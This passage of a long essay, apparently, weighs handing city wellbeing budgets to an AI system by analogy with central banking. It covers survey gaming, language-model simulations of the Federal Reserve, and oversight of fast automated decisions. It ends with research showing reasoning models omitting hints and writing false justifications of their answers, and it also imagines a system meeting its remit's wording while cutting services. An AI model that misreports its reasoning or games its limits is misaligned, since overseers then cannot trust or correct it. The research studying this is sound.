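Rate-setters can plan around a delay of one to two years, but wellbeing policies take effect at different speeds. Cancelling a night bus hurts passengers that night, whereas teaching schoolchildren to resolve conflicts might improve trust at work 20 years later. A system that learned only from recent survey answers would favour whatever worked quickly. Barrington-Leigh would have departments forecast the slow effects and use his database to convert them into changes in life satisfaction, much as a monetary policy committee relies on inflation forecasts.

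These forecasts could go wrong for a reason familiar from central banking. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a statistical pattern observed under one policy may disappear under another, because people change their behaviour. *Wellbeing Public Policy Needs More Theory* (Fabian, Agarwala and colleagues, 2021) applies his argument to wellbeing. For example, researchers know that people in many rich countries are less satisfied in middle age, but not whether the cause is overwork, poor emotional skills or something in the culture, each of which would justify a different policy. Education is one of the strongest predictors of life satisfaction across cities, but usually a weak one across individuals. An official who used the figure for cities to predict what a degree would do for one student would overestimate the benefit.

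Fabian and colleagues do not conclude that governments should wait for a complete theory. They point out that central bankers seem to have more control over the economy than they did in the Great Depression, even though they can hardly experiment on whole economies. A wellbeing agency could experiment more easily, since a city can introduce a service in some districts before others.

The same rating may also come to stand for a different level of satisfaction, a problem researchers call scale norming. Someone who has been ill for years may start to call a tolerable day a 7 when they would once have called it a 5. If people's standards rise as their lives improve, their ratings may stay flat and make a successful policy look useless. Fabian and colleagues think the surveys are good enough for spotting broad trends in large samples, but not yet for work that covers long periods or needs great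 precision, as weekly budgeting does.

Price indexes also change, because statisticians regularly update the list of goods they track, but anyone can check the prices of those goods. Wellbeing ratings are harder to verify because there is no way to check whether two people who answer 7 mean the same thing.

Life satisfaction is also measured on a scale with a maximum, so ministers could not set a permanent rate of improvement, as they can with a 2% inflation target. Average satisfaction that starts at 7.5 and rises by 0.1 a year reaches the maximum of 10 after 25 years. Ministers would have to choose a level to reach and decide what the agency should do afterwards.

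### Whose gains count

Suppose the city can raise either 10,000 fairly contented people from 8 to 8.2 or 1,500 miserable people from 3 to 4. The first option adds 2,000 points in total and the second adds 1,500. If the council counts each point 1.5 times for people below 5, the second option scores 2,250 and ranks higher, but the council can't derive that weight from the survey.

Advocates of a wellbeing goal accept this. Dolan and colleagues want to balance total wellbeing against unfair inequality and also consider how well people's lives have gone since birth. They say governments may protect a basic level of civil liberty even when reducing it would raise wellbeing. Barrington-Leigh leaves the weights to political debate, which he expects to be no harder than debates about income inequality.

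Inflation figures also contain weights. The main index usually weights each good by total household spending on it, so rich households influence it more than poor ones. Rate-setters do not use the index to choose which households to help, but a budget system would use life satisfaction to do so, so whoever set the weights would decide a large part of the budget. By Tucker's test on distribution, elected politicians have to set them.

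### Ways to cheat

Charles Goodhart, who later served on the Bank of England's first monetary policy committee, observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. Life satisfaction would be unusually vulnerable to this problem, and not only because statisticians might be dishonest. A council could raise its average score by making the city so expensive that its poorest and unhappiest residents moved away. It could also concentrate its spending on the kinds of people who answer surveys.

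Residents would have a motive to distort the figures too. A shopkeeper gains nothing by misreporting the price of milk to the statistics office, but if people learned that low wellbeing scores brought money to their district, some would answer 3 when they meant 6. An index built from objective measures, like Barrington-Leigh's, would be less vulnerable to such answers but easier for officials to target. They might cut recorded unemployment by pushing people into jobs that made them miserable. An independent survey office that kept some of its samples secret would make both kinds of cheating harder, and the city could check its index against those samples.

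### Who should choose the measure

Even a precise and honestly reported measure of wellbeing would not settle what government is for. Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, and Ramandeep Singh criticized the proposal by Frijters and his co-authors in *Happiness Economics as Technocracy* (2020). Technocracy is rule by experts, and they worry that economists would present a contested idea of the good life as a technical finding.

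In *Democratising Measurement* (2022), Alexandrova and Mark Fabian explain why the word "wellbeing" causes this problem. People use it both to describe how someone's life is going and to judge whether that life is good or bad. Scientists have no special authority over the judgement, so Alexandrova and Fabian argue that people affected by a policy should help decide what to measure. They tried this with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity, working with its staff and people who had experienced poverty to define thriving for people in financial hardship.

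Layard and his supporters can reply that life satisfaction surveys already let people judge for themselves, because respondents decide how much weight to give family, money or faith. This is a good answer to critics who fear that officials will impose their own list of what matters, but it assumes that people want government to raise their ratings. A woman who looks after her father may rate her life at 5, know that she would rate it higher if he moved to a care home, and still think she is doing the right thing. If she would rather have help at home than be happier without him, a system that maximizes her rating would go against her wishes. Barrington-Leigh concedes that making life satisfaction the headline measure is "ultimately an ethical or philosophical choice".

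Choosing a measure of wellbeing is political, but that does not rule out delegation. Choosing a price index and a 2% inflation target is political too, and British ministers make that choice. Experts should therefore not choose a wellbeing agency's measure by themselves. The choice also matters more than the choice of a price index. When Britain changed its index in 2003, the new target was half a point lower, whereas a switch from life satisfaction to daily mood could change which services a city funds.

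The Spinoff's *How to design a wellbeing ‘meta-law’ that could actually make a difference* (2025) proposes that, after a national debate, an assembly of about 100 New Zealanders choose five to ten wellbeing measures. Parliament would write them into law, and the country could renew them every decade or so. The article argues that a short list would hold public attention better than the 141 measures that bogged down the last Labour government, or the 50 Welsh indicators, fewer than half of which are moving in the right direction.

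An assembly would largely answer Alexandrova and Fabian, but a list of ten goals creates the difficulty Layard wanted to avoid. If safer streets and cleaner rivers compete for the same money, somebody has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Unless the assembly also ranked its goals, whoever ran the budget would make that choice, just as Congress left the Federal Reserve to choose between jobs and stable prices.

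## Rules and language models that set or imitate interest-rate decisions

People would still make a wellbeing agency's decisions. In monetary policy, some economists have wanted a formula to set interest rates instead of people, and since 2024 researchers have built groups of language models that imitate the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee.

### Friedman's fixed growth rate

In *A Program for Monetary Stability* (1960), Milton Friedman proposed that the central bank increase the amount of money by the same percentage every year, between 3 and 5%, in booms and recessions alike. He later said that a computer could replace the Federal Reserve. He worried mainly that monetary policy works slowly and unpredictably, so officials who try to end a recession may stimulate an economy that has already recovered. A fixed growth rate would also leave politicians with no decision to influence.

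Total spending equals the amount of money multiplied by its velocity, the number of times a year the average dollar changes hands. In percentage changes, this gives approximately:

inflation = money growth + change in velocity − output growth

If velocity is steady and output grows by 3% a year, money growth of 4% produces inflation of about 1%. But if velocity falls by 4%, the same money growth leaves total spending flat, so either prices fall or output stops growing.

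The velocity of money turned out to be unstable. The Federal Reserve began targeting the money supply in 1979, but new kinds of bank account changed how much money Americans held, and it abandoned the approach in late 1982. Similar trouble with the money supply in Britain led Goodhart to observe that statistical patterns break down when officials use them for control.

### The Taylor rule

The Stanford economist John Taylor (no relation to the Bank of England's Alan Taylor) published a formula for the interest rate itself in *Discretion versus Policy Rules in Practice* (1993):

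i = p + 2 + 0.5(p − 2) + 0.5g

Here i is the central bank's interest rate, p is inflation over the past year, and g is the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. The 2 on its own is Taylor's estimate of the normal interest rate after subtracting inflation, and the 2 in the brackets is the inflation target. With inflation at 4% and output 1% above normal, the rate is 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5, or 7.5%. With inflation on target and output at its normal level, the rate is 4%.

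Each extra point of inflation raises the interest rate by 1.5 points. If the central bank raised the rate by less than the rise in inflation, borrowing would become cheaper after adjusting for inflation, and people would borrow and spend more when prices were already rising too fast.

The formula closely matched what the Federal Reserve had done between 1987 and 1992, although the committee had not been following it. Taylor thought officials should use it as a guide rather than apply it mechanically. One reason is that nobody can observe the output gap. If officials in the example believed output was 3% below normal instead of 1% above, the formula would give 5.5%. Athanasios Orphanides showed in 2001 that the rule's recommendations changed substantially when he used the figures officials had at the time instead of later revisions.

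The formula also fails in deep recessions. With inflation at 1% and output 7% below normal, it gives an interest rate of −1%. Central banks cannot push rates far below zero because people would hold cash instead, so after 2008 they bought bonds, which the formula does not cover.

### Why Congress left the decision to a committee

Congress has come close to imposing rules. A 1978 law required the Federal Reserve to announce target ranges for money growth, but it let officials miss them if conditions changed, and the requirement lapsed in 2000. In 2015 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have made the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee publish its own formula and explain how it differed from the Taylor rule. The committee could still have departed from its formula if it gave reasons, and congressional auditors would have checked whether it had complied. Janet Yellen,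 then the Federal Reserve's chair, told the House in 2014 that committing to a mathematical rule would be "a grave mistake". The House passed a similar bill in 2017, but the Senate voted on neither.

A formula would give legislators a benchmark that the committee cannot adjust afterwards to excuse its mistakes. But Congress can get much of this benefit without requiring the committee to follow a formula. Since 2017, the Federal Reserve's reports to Congress have usually shown the interest rates that several formulas would produce.

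Committees prefer judgement partly because no single model covers everything they need to consider. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026) reports that the Bank of England has more than forty models besides its main economic model, and concludes that the published forecast is best understood as the staff's judgement. Bernanke's review showed the drawbacks of relying on so many manual corrections, but judgement also allowed the Bank to cut rates in March 2020 before official figures had recorded any fall in output. The Taylor rule, using the previous quarter's figures, would hardly have changed the rate.

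### Committees made of language models

A language model predicts the next words in a text, so it can write what a particular official might say. Researchers give several copies of a model different personas, supply them with economic data, and have them debate and vote. An early attempt, *MiniFed* (2024), matched six of the Federal Reserve's eight interest-rate decisions in 2018.

*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) simulates three members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, each representing a type of official identified by grouping real ones. The best version correctly predicted 15 of the 16 decisions in 2023 and 2024 (93.75%). Its average error of 0.0156 percentage points is consistent with one quarter-point miss in 16 meetings. It got the direction right every time, so the miss must have been in the size of a change, probably the half-point cut of September 2024.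 With so few meetings, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 70% to nearly 100%.

The system also used the odds of a rate change implied by traders' bets two days before each meeting, when the outcome is usually fairly clear. Hou and colleagues did not test a forecaster that copied those odds, so their result does not show how much the simulated debate added. They compared the system with a simple statistical formula, but the formula predicted only five directions correctly, while always predicting no change would have been right nine times.

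Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa (2025), in *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs*, gave seven copies of a model beliefs ranging from strongly hawkish, meaning keen to raise rates against inflation, to strongly dovish, meaning keen to cut them to help the economy. Their mathematics treats each belief as a hidden cause of the vote:

P(vote) = sum over beliefs of P(vote given belief) × P(belief given the data and the other votes)

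Suppose the evidence makes a member 70% likely to be a hawk and 30% likely to be a dove. If hawks vote for a rise 80% of the time and doves 10%, the chance of a vote for a rise is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 59%. In the experiment, though, the researchers assigned the beliefs, and each copy could read the others'.

Takano and colleagues tested the system on 60 difficult meetings, leaving out those where the decision was the same as the one before or after. It predicted 31 decisions correctly, one more than always predicting no change would have, and only 4 of the 15 cuts. In their tallies, votes for no change rose from 234 to 296 out of 420 during the debates, although they conclude that debate reduced the models' bias towards leaving rates alone.

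Helm and Dassori (2026), in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, built personas of 17 Federal Reserve officials from 24,333 extracts of their public statements. They gave each persona current economic figures, asked it 30 questions, and averaged how hawkish the answers were. The index correctly classified 22 of 32 decisions between 2022 and 2025 but missed all six cuts. The Taylor rule got 17 right, and repeating the previous decision got 25.

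*FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) simulates all twelve voting members of the Federal Open Market Committee, using officials' biographies, their speeches and the data available at the time. The simulated members discuss the economy, each names a preferred rate, and the chair then proposes one. If most members dissent, the committee adopts the median preference. Over 218 meetings, the simulation missed the actual rate by 0.083 percentage points on average, against 0.126 for always predicting no change and 0.396 for the Taylor rule. A mechanical vote based on the same initial opinions missed by only 0.075, so the discussion did not improve accuracy.

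| Simulation | Meetings | Correct predictions | Correct if always "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 16, 2023–24 | 15 | 9 |
| Takano and colleagues | 60 difficult ones, 2000–2025 | 31 | 30 |
| Helm and Dassori | 32, 2022–25 | 22 | 15 |
| Kazinnik and Sinclair | 218, 2000–2026 | 198 | 144 |

The last three rows show whether each simulation correctly predicted a rise, a cut or no change. The first row also requires the right size of change.

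Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulation starts each meeting from the real committee's previous rate and statement, which often give clues to the next decision. In *Discussion of FOMC in Silico* (2026), Holm-Hadulla, an ECB economist giving his own views, noted that an earlier version of the simulation was much less accurate without this information. He added that real committees also decide on bond purchases and what to say about future rates, and that their members read different sources.

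### Whether the models already knew the answers

All four simulations use OpenAI's GPT-4o or its smaller version, GPT-4o mini. Kazinnik and Sinclair give the model's training cutoff as October 2023, so its training data may include the Federal Reserve's decision at any earlier meeting. When they asked it for past decisions without giving it any economic data, it got 97.2% right.

They argue that the simulation did not rely on this memory. Its average error was 0.082 points for meetings before the cutoff and 0.091 for the 22 after it, and the difference is not statistically significant. Nine of its ten largest errors came at meetings whose outcomes the model could recall, such as the emergency cut of March 2020.

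This is good evidence against simple copying, but the later meetings don't show much forecasting skill. The Federal Reserve changed rates at six of those 22 meetings, by 1.75 percentage points in total, so always predicting no change would have missed by only 0.080 points on average. The simulation misses partly because it predicts exact rates instead of quarter-point steps. Scoring only the direction of each decision avoids that problem, but the simulation got 18 of 23 right from September 2023 to June 2026, and always predicting no change would have got 17.

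Forecasts made before a decision are the best test. Kazinnik and Sinclair's early forecasts were a cut for April 2026 and a rise for June, but the committee left rates unchanged both times. Their finished version matches both decisions, but they already knew the outcomes when they finished it. Their July paper lists a provisional forecast of 3.75% for September, halfway between no change and the quarter-point rise the committee made.

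The other three studies give weaker evidence on this point:

- Six of the 16 meetings in Hou and colleagues' test took place before October 2023. They argue that their agents reasoned from data instead of recalling outcomes, but did not compare results before and after the cutoff.
- Takano and colleagues' prompt names the month of each meeting, which could help a model remember what happened. Its low score suggests that it got little benefit from this.
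- Helm and Dassori's index did no better than always predicting no change after the cutoff. They also found that accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.75 if they let the personas read meeting transcripts before the Federal Reserve had published them.

Better evidence will accumulate slowly. Predicting no change at every meeting was right 74% of the time from September 2023 to June 2026. If that rate holds and a model's true accuracy is 90%, researchers would need about 48 meetings, or six years, for an 80% chance of showing that the model is better. Newer models may forecast better, but their training data also covers more past meetings, which leaves fewer for a fair test.

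### A simulated president

Kazinnik and Sinclair also used their committee to study political pressure. In a simulation of the July 2026 meeting, a president demanded a rate of 2.625%, a point below the current one. When only the chair gave in, the other members rejected the proposal and the final rate was 3.80% instead of 3.81%. When the president campaigned publicly, members' preferences shifted and the rate fell by about 0.1 points. A public demand for a one-point rise had a similar effect in the other direction.

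The captured chair lost because of a rule the researchers wrote, an automatic fallback to the median, which the real committee does not have. The models may also have learned from many articles that central bankers should resist politicians. The results depend on how the instructions are worded, too. In an earlier version, *FOMC In Silico* (2025), political pressure made the simulated members disagree more. But instructions in earlier versions told members to consider their careers and described the chair's authority as "severely reduced", so the greater disagreement is weak evidence of how real officials would behave.

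Changing the members had a much larger effect. In a scenario with rising unemployment and persistent inflation, the researchers replaced four of the twelve members with past officials. The rate ended 2026 at 4.06% with four hawks and at 2.38% with four doves. Replacing Powell with Warsh as chair made almost no difference, which fits the real committee's decision to raise rates under Warsh.

### Why predicting a decision is not making a good one

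A program can predict interest-rate decisions accurately without exercising any judgement. In Helm and Dassori's test, repeating the previous decision was right 78% of the time, but a program that did this would have raised rates at every meeting since 2022 if it had taken over after a rise that year. This weakens the argument in *SimFOMC*, from the Blockworks newsletter, that a model that can reliably predict what people will do could do their jobs, and that Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulation is therefore ready to replace the Federal Reserve.

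A language model that perfectly imitated a rate-setting committee would repeat its mistakes, such as the Bank of England's slow response to inflation in 2021. These models also depend on the people they would replace, because they learn from officials' speeches and the committee's latest statement. A disbanded committee would no longer produce this material.

Nobody can rerun history to check whether a program would have produced better inflation and employment than a central bank did. Natascha Hinterlang and Alina Tänzer used a simulation instead in *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning* (2021). Their program learned by trial and error to set interest rates in a simulated American economy estimated from data for 1987 to 2007. Its best rules reduced the combined loss from missing the inflation and output targets by more than 40% compared with the Federal Reserve's actual decisions.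 But the simulation assumed that people would respond to the new rules as they had to the old ones, an assumption Robert Lucas had warned against.

A city could make the same mistake with its budget. A model trained on past council decisions might predict the next one very well, but its accuracy would not show whether that decision would improve residents' lives.

### Six criteria for using AI

Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, propose six criteria for judging whether a financial authority should use AI for a task. They ask whether there is enough data to learn from, whether the rules change in response to events (mutability), and whether the objectives are clear. They also ask whether one official could make the decision or it needs wider agreement (authority), whether a human can clearly take responsibility for any damage,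 and how serious a mistake would be.

They rate several tasks but not interest-rate decisions, so the middle column below is a judgement based on their criteria.

| Criterion | Routine forecasting | Ordinary rate decision | Global financial crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Ample | Limited, with few turning points | Very rare or unavailable |
| Mutability | Very low | Low | Full |
| Objectives | Mostly clear | Clear in Britain, unranked in the US | Complex and conflicting |
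| Authority | One official | A committee | Several bodies and countries |
| Responsibility | Clear | Clear, through named votes | Unclear even afterwards |
| Consequences | Moderate | Large, but later meetings can correct some errors | Very severe |

Ordinary rate decisions fall between the tasks that suit AI and those that don't. The greater danger is that normal conditions can turn into a crisis within days, as they did in March 2020. Policymakers who had come to trust a system in calm years would then be using it in conditions its data barely covered, and Danielsson and Uthemann warn that AI can give confident advice even when it has little relevant data.

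They also worry that many institutions using the same few AI systems would share the same blind spots. The simulated committees have a similar problem, since twelve personas running on one model are much less independent than twelve people.

### What central banks use AI for

Central banks have so far kept AI out of interest-rate votes. Michele Bullock, governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia, said in September 2025 that the bank was not using AI to set monetary policy. The journalist Leika Kihara reported that few central banks may be ready to let AI set rates, though a growing number use it to streamline operations. Policymakers are interested in the simulations, however. Kazinnik and Sinclair thank participants at a Bank of England Monetary Policy Committee meeting for their comments. Sinclair has compared their model to a flight simulator, according to Columbian College of Arts and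 Sciences' *Faux Fed, Real Stakes*.

Some research uses language models to simulate how markets react to what central banks say. In *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2026), Umberto Collodel, an economist at the Central Bank of Malta, had a language model play 30 traders reacting to 293 ECB press conferences. The more the simulated traders disagreed, the more market interest rates tended to move the next day, with a correlation of about 0.5. A central bank could use such a simulation to test a draft statement before publishing it. That could make statements clearer, but officials might also choose wording that calms traders over wording that tells the public how uncertain the officials are.

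British and American law gives the vote on interest rates to people, so a committee member who followed an AI system's advice would still be legally responsible for that vote and have to defend it to legislators. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that the usual remedies for an official's mistakes would not fit an AI system that made the decisions itself. An authority can retrain or dismiss an official, but it might use one AI system for every decision, and that system may be unable to explain its reasoning to a court.

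Keeping AI in an advisory role may not preserve human control for long. Danielsson and Uthemann share the worry in the VoxEU column that officials will come to depend on a system they trust. They add that the system might present one sensible option beside several disastrous ones, as human advisers sometimes do. A committee could guard against this by having its members record their preferred rates before they see the AI's recommendation. Legislators could then see how often members changed their minds and ask why.

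## Which parts of the arrangement could carry over to a wellbeing-optimizing AI

A council borrowing from central banking for a wellbeing-optimizing AI would have to decide which parts to take. New Zealand, Britain, the euro area and the United States delegate monetary policy for much the same reason, because governments gain by promising low inflation and then breaking the promise. The other parts of the arrangement differ among them.

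| | New Zealand | Britain | Euro area | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Stable prices in law, with a numerical range | Treasury restates 2% every year | Treaty requires stable prices, the bank chose 2% | Congress listed unranked goals, the bank chose 2% |
| Published reasons | Regular policy statements | Minutes, named votes and members' statements | Press conferences and accounts without named votes | Named votes, press conferences, transcripts after five years |
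| Hearings | Parliament | About four a year | Four a year, before a parliament that cannot change the treaty alone | Congress, which can change the law |
| Sanctions | The 1989 law allowed dismissal for inadequate performance | Ministers can refuse a second term | Almost none, since executives serve one term | Removal for cause, which courts are still defining |
| Override | Published order, for a limited time | Emergencies only, three months at most | None | None |

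All four central banks work towards a published inflation target, explain their decisions and answer questions from legislators. The target probably matters most for holding them accountable. None of the four countries or blocs dismissed a rate-setter over the inflation that followed the pandemic, but everybody could see how far inflation was from 2%.

Central banks mainly face limits on instruments that could favour particular people. None of the four legislatures caps how far a committee may move interest rates, but the EU treaty bans the ECB from lending to governments, and the British Chancellor has to approve the ceiling on bond purchases. A city budget resembles bond purchases more than interest rates, because each transfer helps some residents at the expense of others. The city would therefore need tight limits on how far the AI could change the budget, even though interest rates have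 no such limits.

### Whether wellbeing policy has a commitment problem

Few of a city's decisions involve a promise that people rely on and politicians gain by breaking. Nobody makes costly plans on the assumption that the council will pay for 400 home visits in March instead of 380, so changing that number breaks no promise. The city still needs to move money quickly if a cold spell puts frail residents at risk.

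The night bus is an exception. Even there, a notice period would protect passengers better than insulating the system from the council.

The closest match to inflation is spending that pays off slowly, such as school lessons in resolving conflicts. A council facing an election in May would gain more votes by spending the money on something people notice by April. Tucker's commitment test would cover this problem. The remedy is for the council to fix the budget for several years, which would also restrain an AI system that learned only from each week's survey.

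Setting interest rates is unusual because the decision needs both speed and protection from politicians. In a city, the decisions that need speed are mostly different from those that need protection. The survey office has the strongest claim to protection, because councillors who have promised to respect the life satisfaction figures gain by changing the questionnaire when the figures are disappointing. Fixed terms and legal protection are much easier to justify for the people who measure wellbeing than for the system that spends the money.

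### A specimen remit

The council could write the system's instructions much as the Treasury writes the Bank of England's remit. Suppose the city has 200,000 adults and spends £10 million a year on each of three services: home visits, debt advice and buses. A first draft might read:

1. Goal. Raise residents' average life satisfaction from 7.0 to 7.1 within four years. When comparing options, count each point gained by someone who rates their life below 5 as 1.5 points.
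2. Means. Each week, move money among home visits, debt advice and buses. Change nothing else, including fares, the rules on who qualifies for help, and the survey.
3. Limits. Cut no service's yearly budget by more than 1% in a week or 10% in a year. Withdraw no bus route without two years' notice.
4. Reasons. Publish with each change how many people it should help and harm, by how much, and when the council can check the forecast.
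5. Measurement. An independent survey office asks the questions and keeps part of its sample secret from the system.
6. Hearings. The director of services answers for the system every three months. An analyst who works only for councillors attends.
7. Correction. If results fall short of the forecasts for two quarters in a row, the system stops and the director proposes changes.
8. Override. A majority of councillors may reverse any change or switch the system off, and must publish their reasons. The remit expires after two years unless the council renews it.

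The expiry date adapts a proposal in *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) that laws should end emergency AI systems automatically and let independent review boards revoke permission for them. A central bank with a two-year licence would struggle to convince anyone that it would still be fighting inflation in year three. The city loses much less from an expiry date, because few residents rely on the system itself continuing.

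### Where the remit fails

The goal is the weakest part of the arrangement, because the system has too little influence over it. In the earlier example, £1 million buys 1,000 WELLBYs if the city spends it on debt advice and 400 if it spends it on buses. Moving the full 10% of the bus budget to debt advice would therefore gain 600 WELLBYs a year, or 0.003 points for each of the city's 200,000 adults. Even if the system closed the bus service and debt advice stayed just as effective at twice the size, the average would rise by only 0.03 points.

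The survey could not detect the smaller gain, a change of 0.003. By the sample-size formula, that would take about seven million respondents in each round, which is 35 times the adult population. A recession or a bad winter could also move the average by far more than the system would, so the council would be praising or blaming the system for changes it did not cause.

This removes the target that the rest of central banking depends on, one that the committee can influence and anyone can check. To get something similar, the council would have to replace the citywide goal with a narrower one, such as the largest gain per pound in trials that compare people who receive a service with people still waiting for it. Councillors could then check each forecast against a measured result. But few voters would follow a table of trial results as easily as a 2% inflation target, so the councillors' analyst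 would have to do more of the scrutiny than a central bank's critics do.

Without the yearly cap, a cap of 1% a week would let the system cut a service by 41% in a year. The yearly cap prevents this, but the system could use up its allowance in about ten weeks and then do nothing more for the buses until the next year. The caps would also be much too tight in a flu epidemic, because cutting both other services by the maximum would raise spending on home visits by only 2% in the first week. The remit therefore needs an emergency clause, modelled on the Chancellor's same-day approval of extra bond purchases in March 2020. A named councillor could approve a higher limit for a few weeks, and the full council would then vote on it.

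No wording will cover everything. The remit bans withdrawing a bus route without notice, but a system could keep the route and still cut its night service from three buses an hour to one at 3 a.m. The correction clause has a gap too, because someone has to decide whether a disappointing quarter was the system's fault. In New Zealand and Britain, the central banks themselves calculated how much of a missed target was excusable. The director of services would have the same conflict of interest, so the analyst should make that calculation.

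### From eight decisions a year to 8,760

A councillor who spent ten minutes reading about each decision would need 80 minutes a year for the Bank of England's eight and nearly nine hours for the city system's 52. Some systems would update hourly, making 8,760 decisions a year. Reading about those would take 1,460 hours, most of a working year. With four hearings a year, each hearing would have to cover 2,190 decisions, which leaves about three seconds per decision in a two-hour session.

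The survey gets too few answers to guide hourly updates. At 2,000 answers a week, the city receives about 12 an hour, and chance alone would move their average by nearly 0.6 points. A system that acted every hour would have to respond to other data, such as missed appointments or calls to a helpline, and rely on a forecast of how those affect people's lives.

At this speed, councillors have to oversee the system's rules rather than its individual decisions. They can vote on which services it may touch, how it weighs one person's gain against another's, and which version of the software it runs. A new version can change thousands of later decisions, so it deserves as much attention as a rate vote. If the council allowed eight such changes a year, it could debate each one.

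Limits have to apply to the total as well as to each step. An hourly cap of 0.1% allows much larger total cuts than a weekly cap of 1%, and a year of hourly cuts at that cap would leave a service with almost nothing. The council's payment software should refuse any transfer outside the limits, so that they hold even if the AI system makes a mistake.

An auditor can check a random sample of the remaining decisions. If 1% of a year's 8,760 decisions broke a rule, checking 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. At half an hour each, this would take one person about four weeks. If only nine decisions broke a rule, the chance would fall to about 27%. Sampling works for frequent small faults, but the council would need hard limits to prevent rare disasters.

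### Three checks that can fail together

Auditing a sample of decisions helps only if the auditor can tell good ones from bad, and Rost builds his argument on this condition. In a central bank, disclosure, answering questions and sanctions are separate checks, so if one is weak, the others can still work. If each check would miss a serious mistake half the time, and the misses are unrelated, all three would miss it one time in eight.

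All three checks need overseers who can judge the work for themselves. If legislators lost that ability, they could not evaluate the published reasons, recognize a weak answer, or know when to impose a sanction. The three checks would then succeed or fail together, and in the example the mistake would get through half the time instead of one time in eight.

Rost calls the gap in ability "radical" once it has this effect, so the term describes the relationship between a system and its overseers. His main case is a hypothetical superintelligence with a limited role in government. He gives two reasons people might not understand it. Its reasoning may be opaque because they lack the tools or access to see it, both of which engineers and lawmakers can improve. Or it may be incomprehensible, so that they could read every step and still not follow. He thinks incomprehensible reasoning would need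 new theories of legitimate government, because existing theories assume that the people who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds.

Critics can object that this result is circular, since Rost judges a superhuman system by standards designed for humans. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks largely meet the accountability standard, for example, while a sentencing algorithm partly fails the legitimacy standard. This is a fair answer to the charge that he chose the standards to get his result, but it does not show that they fit every case. Rost concedes that a more permissive theory might base legitimacy on outcomes. Such a theory would also have to show that strong enough constraints can replace people's power to contest decisions, and that good design can make the checks independent again.

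### Narrow systems that have already failed

The city's system would be far simpler than a superintelligence, but opacity alone can defeat several checks at once. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, is an ordinary statistical model, but its developer kept its workings a trade secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider its scores but not to let them determine a sentence, and it required written warnings about the tool's limits. The court couldn't have learned from those warnings that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers, which, according to Rost, researchers later found.

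Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe three failures in public services. An automated fraud check at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims, and claimants had no real way to contest the result because the staff they complained to relied on the same output. After cancelling exams in 2020, the British government awarded school-leaving grades using an algorithm that marked down pupils at disadvantaged schools. A widely used American health algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were because it treated past spending as a measure of need, and hospitals had spent less on them.

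The grading algorithm lasted only a few days after the results came out, because pupils all received their results at once and could compare them with their teachers' assessments. Benefit claimants each saw only their own letter, so they could not see the pattern. The health algorithm's bias came to light only when researchers compared its scores with patients' illnesses. So disclosure, complaints and sanctions can fail together, even when a system has no superhuman ability, if everyone with the power to object depends on its output. The city can avoid this by paying for a separate survey office and analyst and by refusing to buy software whose workings the supplier keeps secret.

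Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue more generally that an AI system borrows its legitimacy from the people who use it, and that when it fails it cannot explain itself, promise to reform or regain trust as an institution can. They are right that the legitimacy is borrowed, but the people who use the system can still be held responsible for its failures. British ministers chose the grading algorithm, apologized for it and withdrew it. The specimen remit therefore makes a director answer for the system, although a director who does not understand it would be of little use at a hearing.

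### Whether a system's reasons show how it decided

If a language model makes the weekly decisions, it can also write down the reasons for them. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. Councillors would naturally read it as a record of the decision, like the minutes of a meeting.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this assumption in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Researchers slipped a hint about the answer into a question and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias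 respostas* (2026) in the Brazilian magazine Exame.

A model can also describe its own methods wrongly when nobody is trying to mislead it. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation, but when asked for its method, it described carrying the one. Barez, Wu and colleagues also analysed 1,000 recent papers and found that the main claims in a fifth of them depended on treating a model's description of its reasoning as an account of how it really works.

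The hint test may exaggerate the problem. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the steps a model writes even if the model never mentions it. For some models, other measures rated as faithful more than half of the explanations that the hint test had labeled unfaithful. Some evidence also suggests that a model's reasoning is more reliable when it needs to write the steps down to reach the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) contrasts this with "performative" reasoning, where the model keeps writing after it has settled on an answer. A justification that the city's system wrote after moving the money would be closer to performative reasoning.

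Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked a more practical question: does reading a model's explanation help somebody predict what it will do next? They showed other models one of its decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and asked what it would decide about a slightly different patient. Their score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

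score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 76% with it, the score is 0.06 / 0.30, or 20%. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37%, so the explanations contained information. But 5 to 15% of them were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

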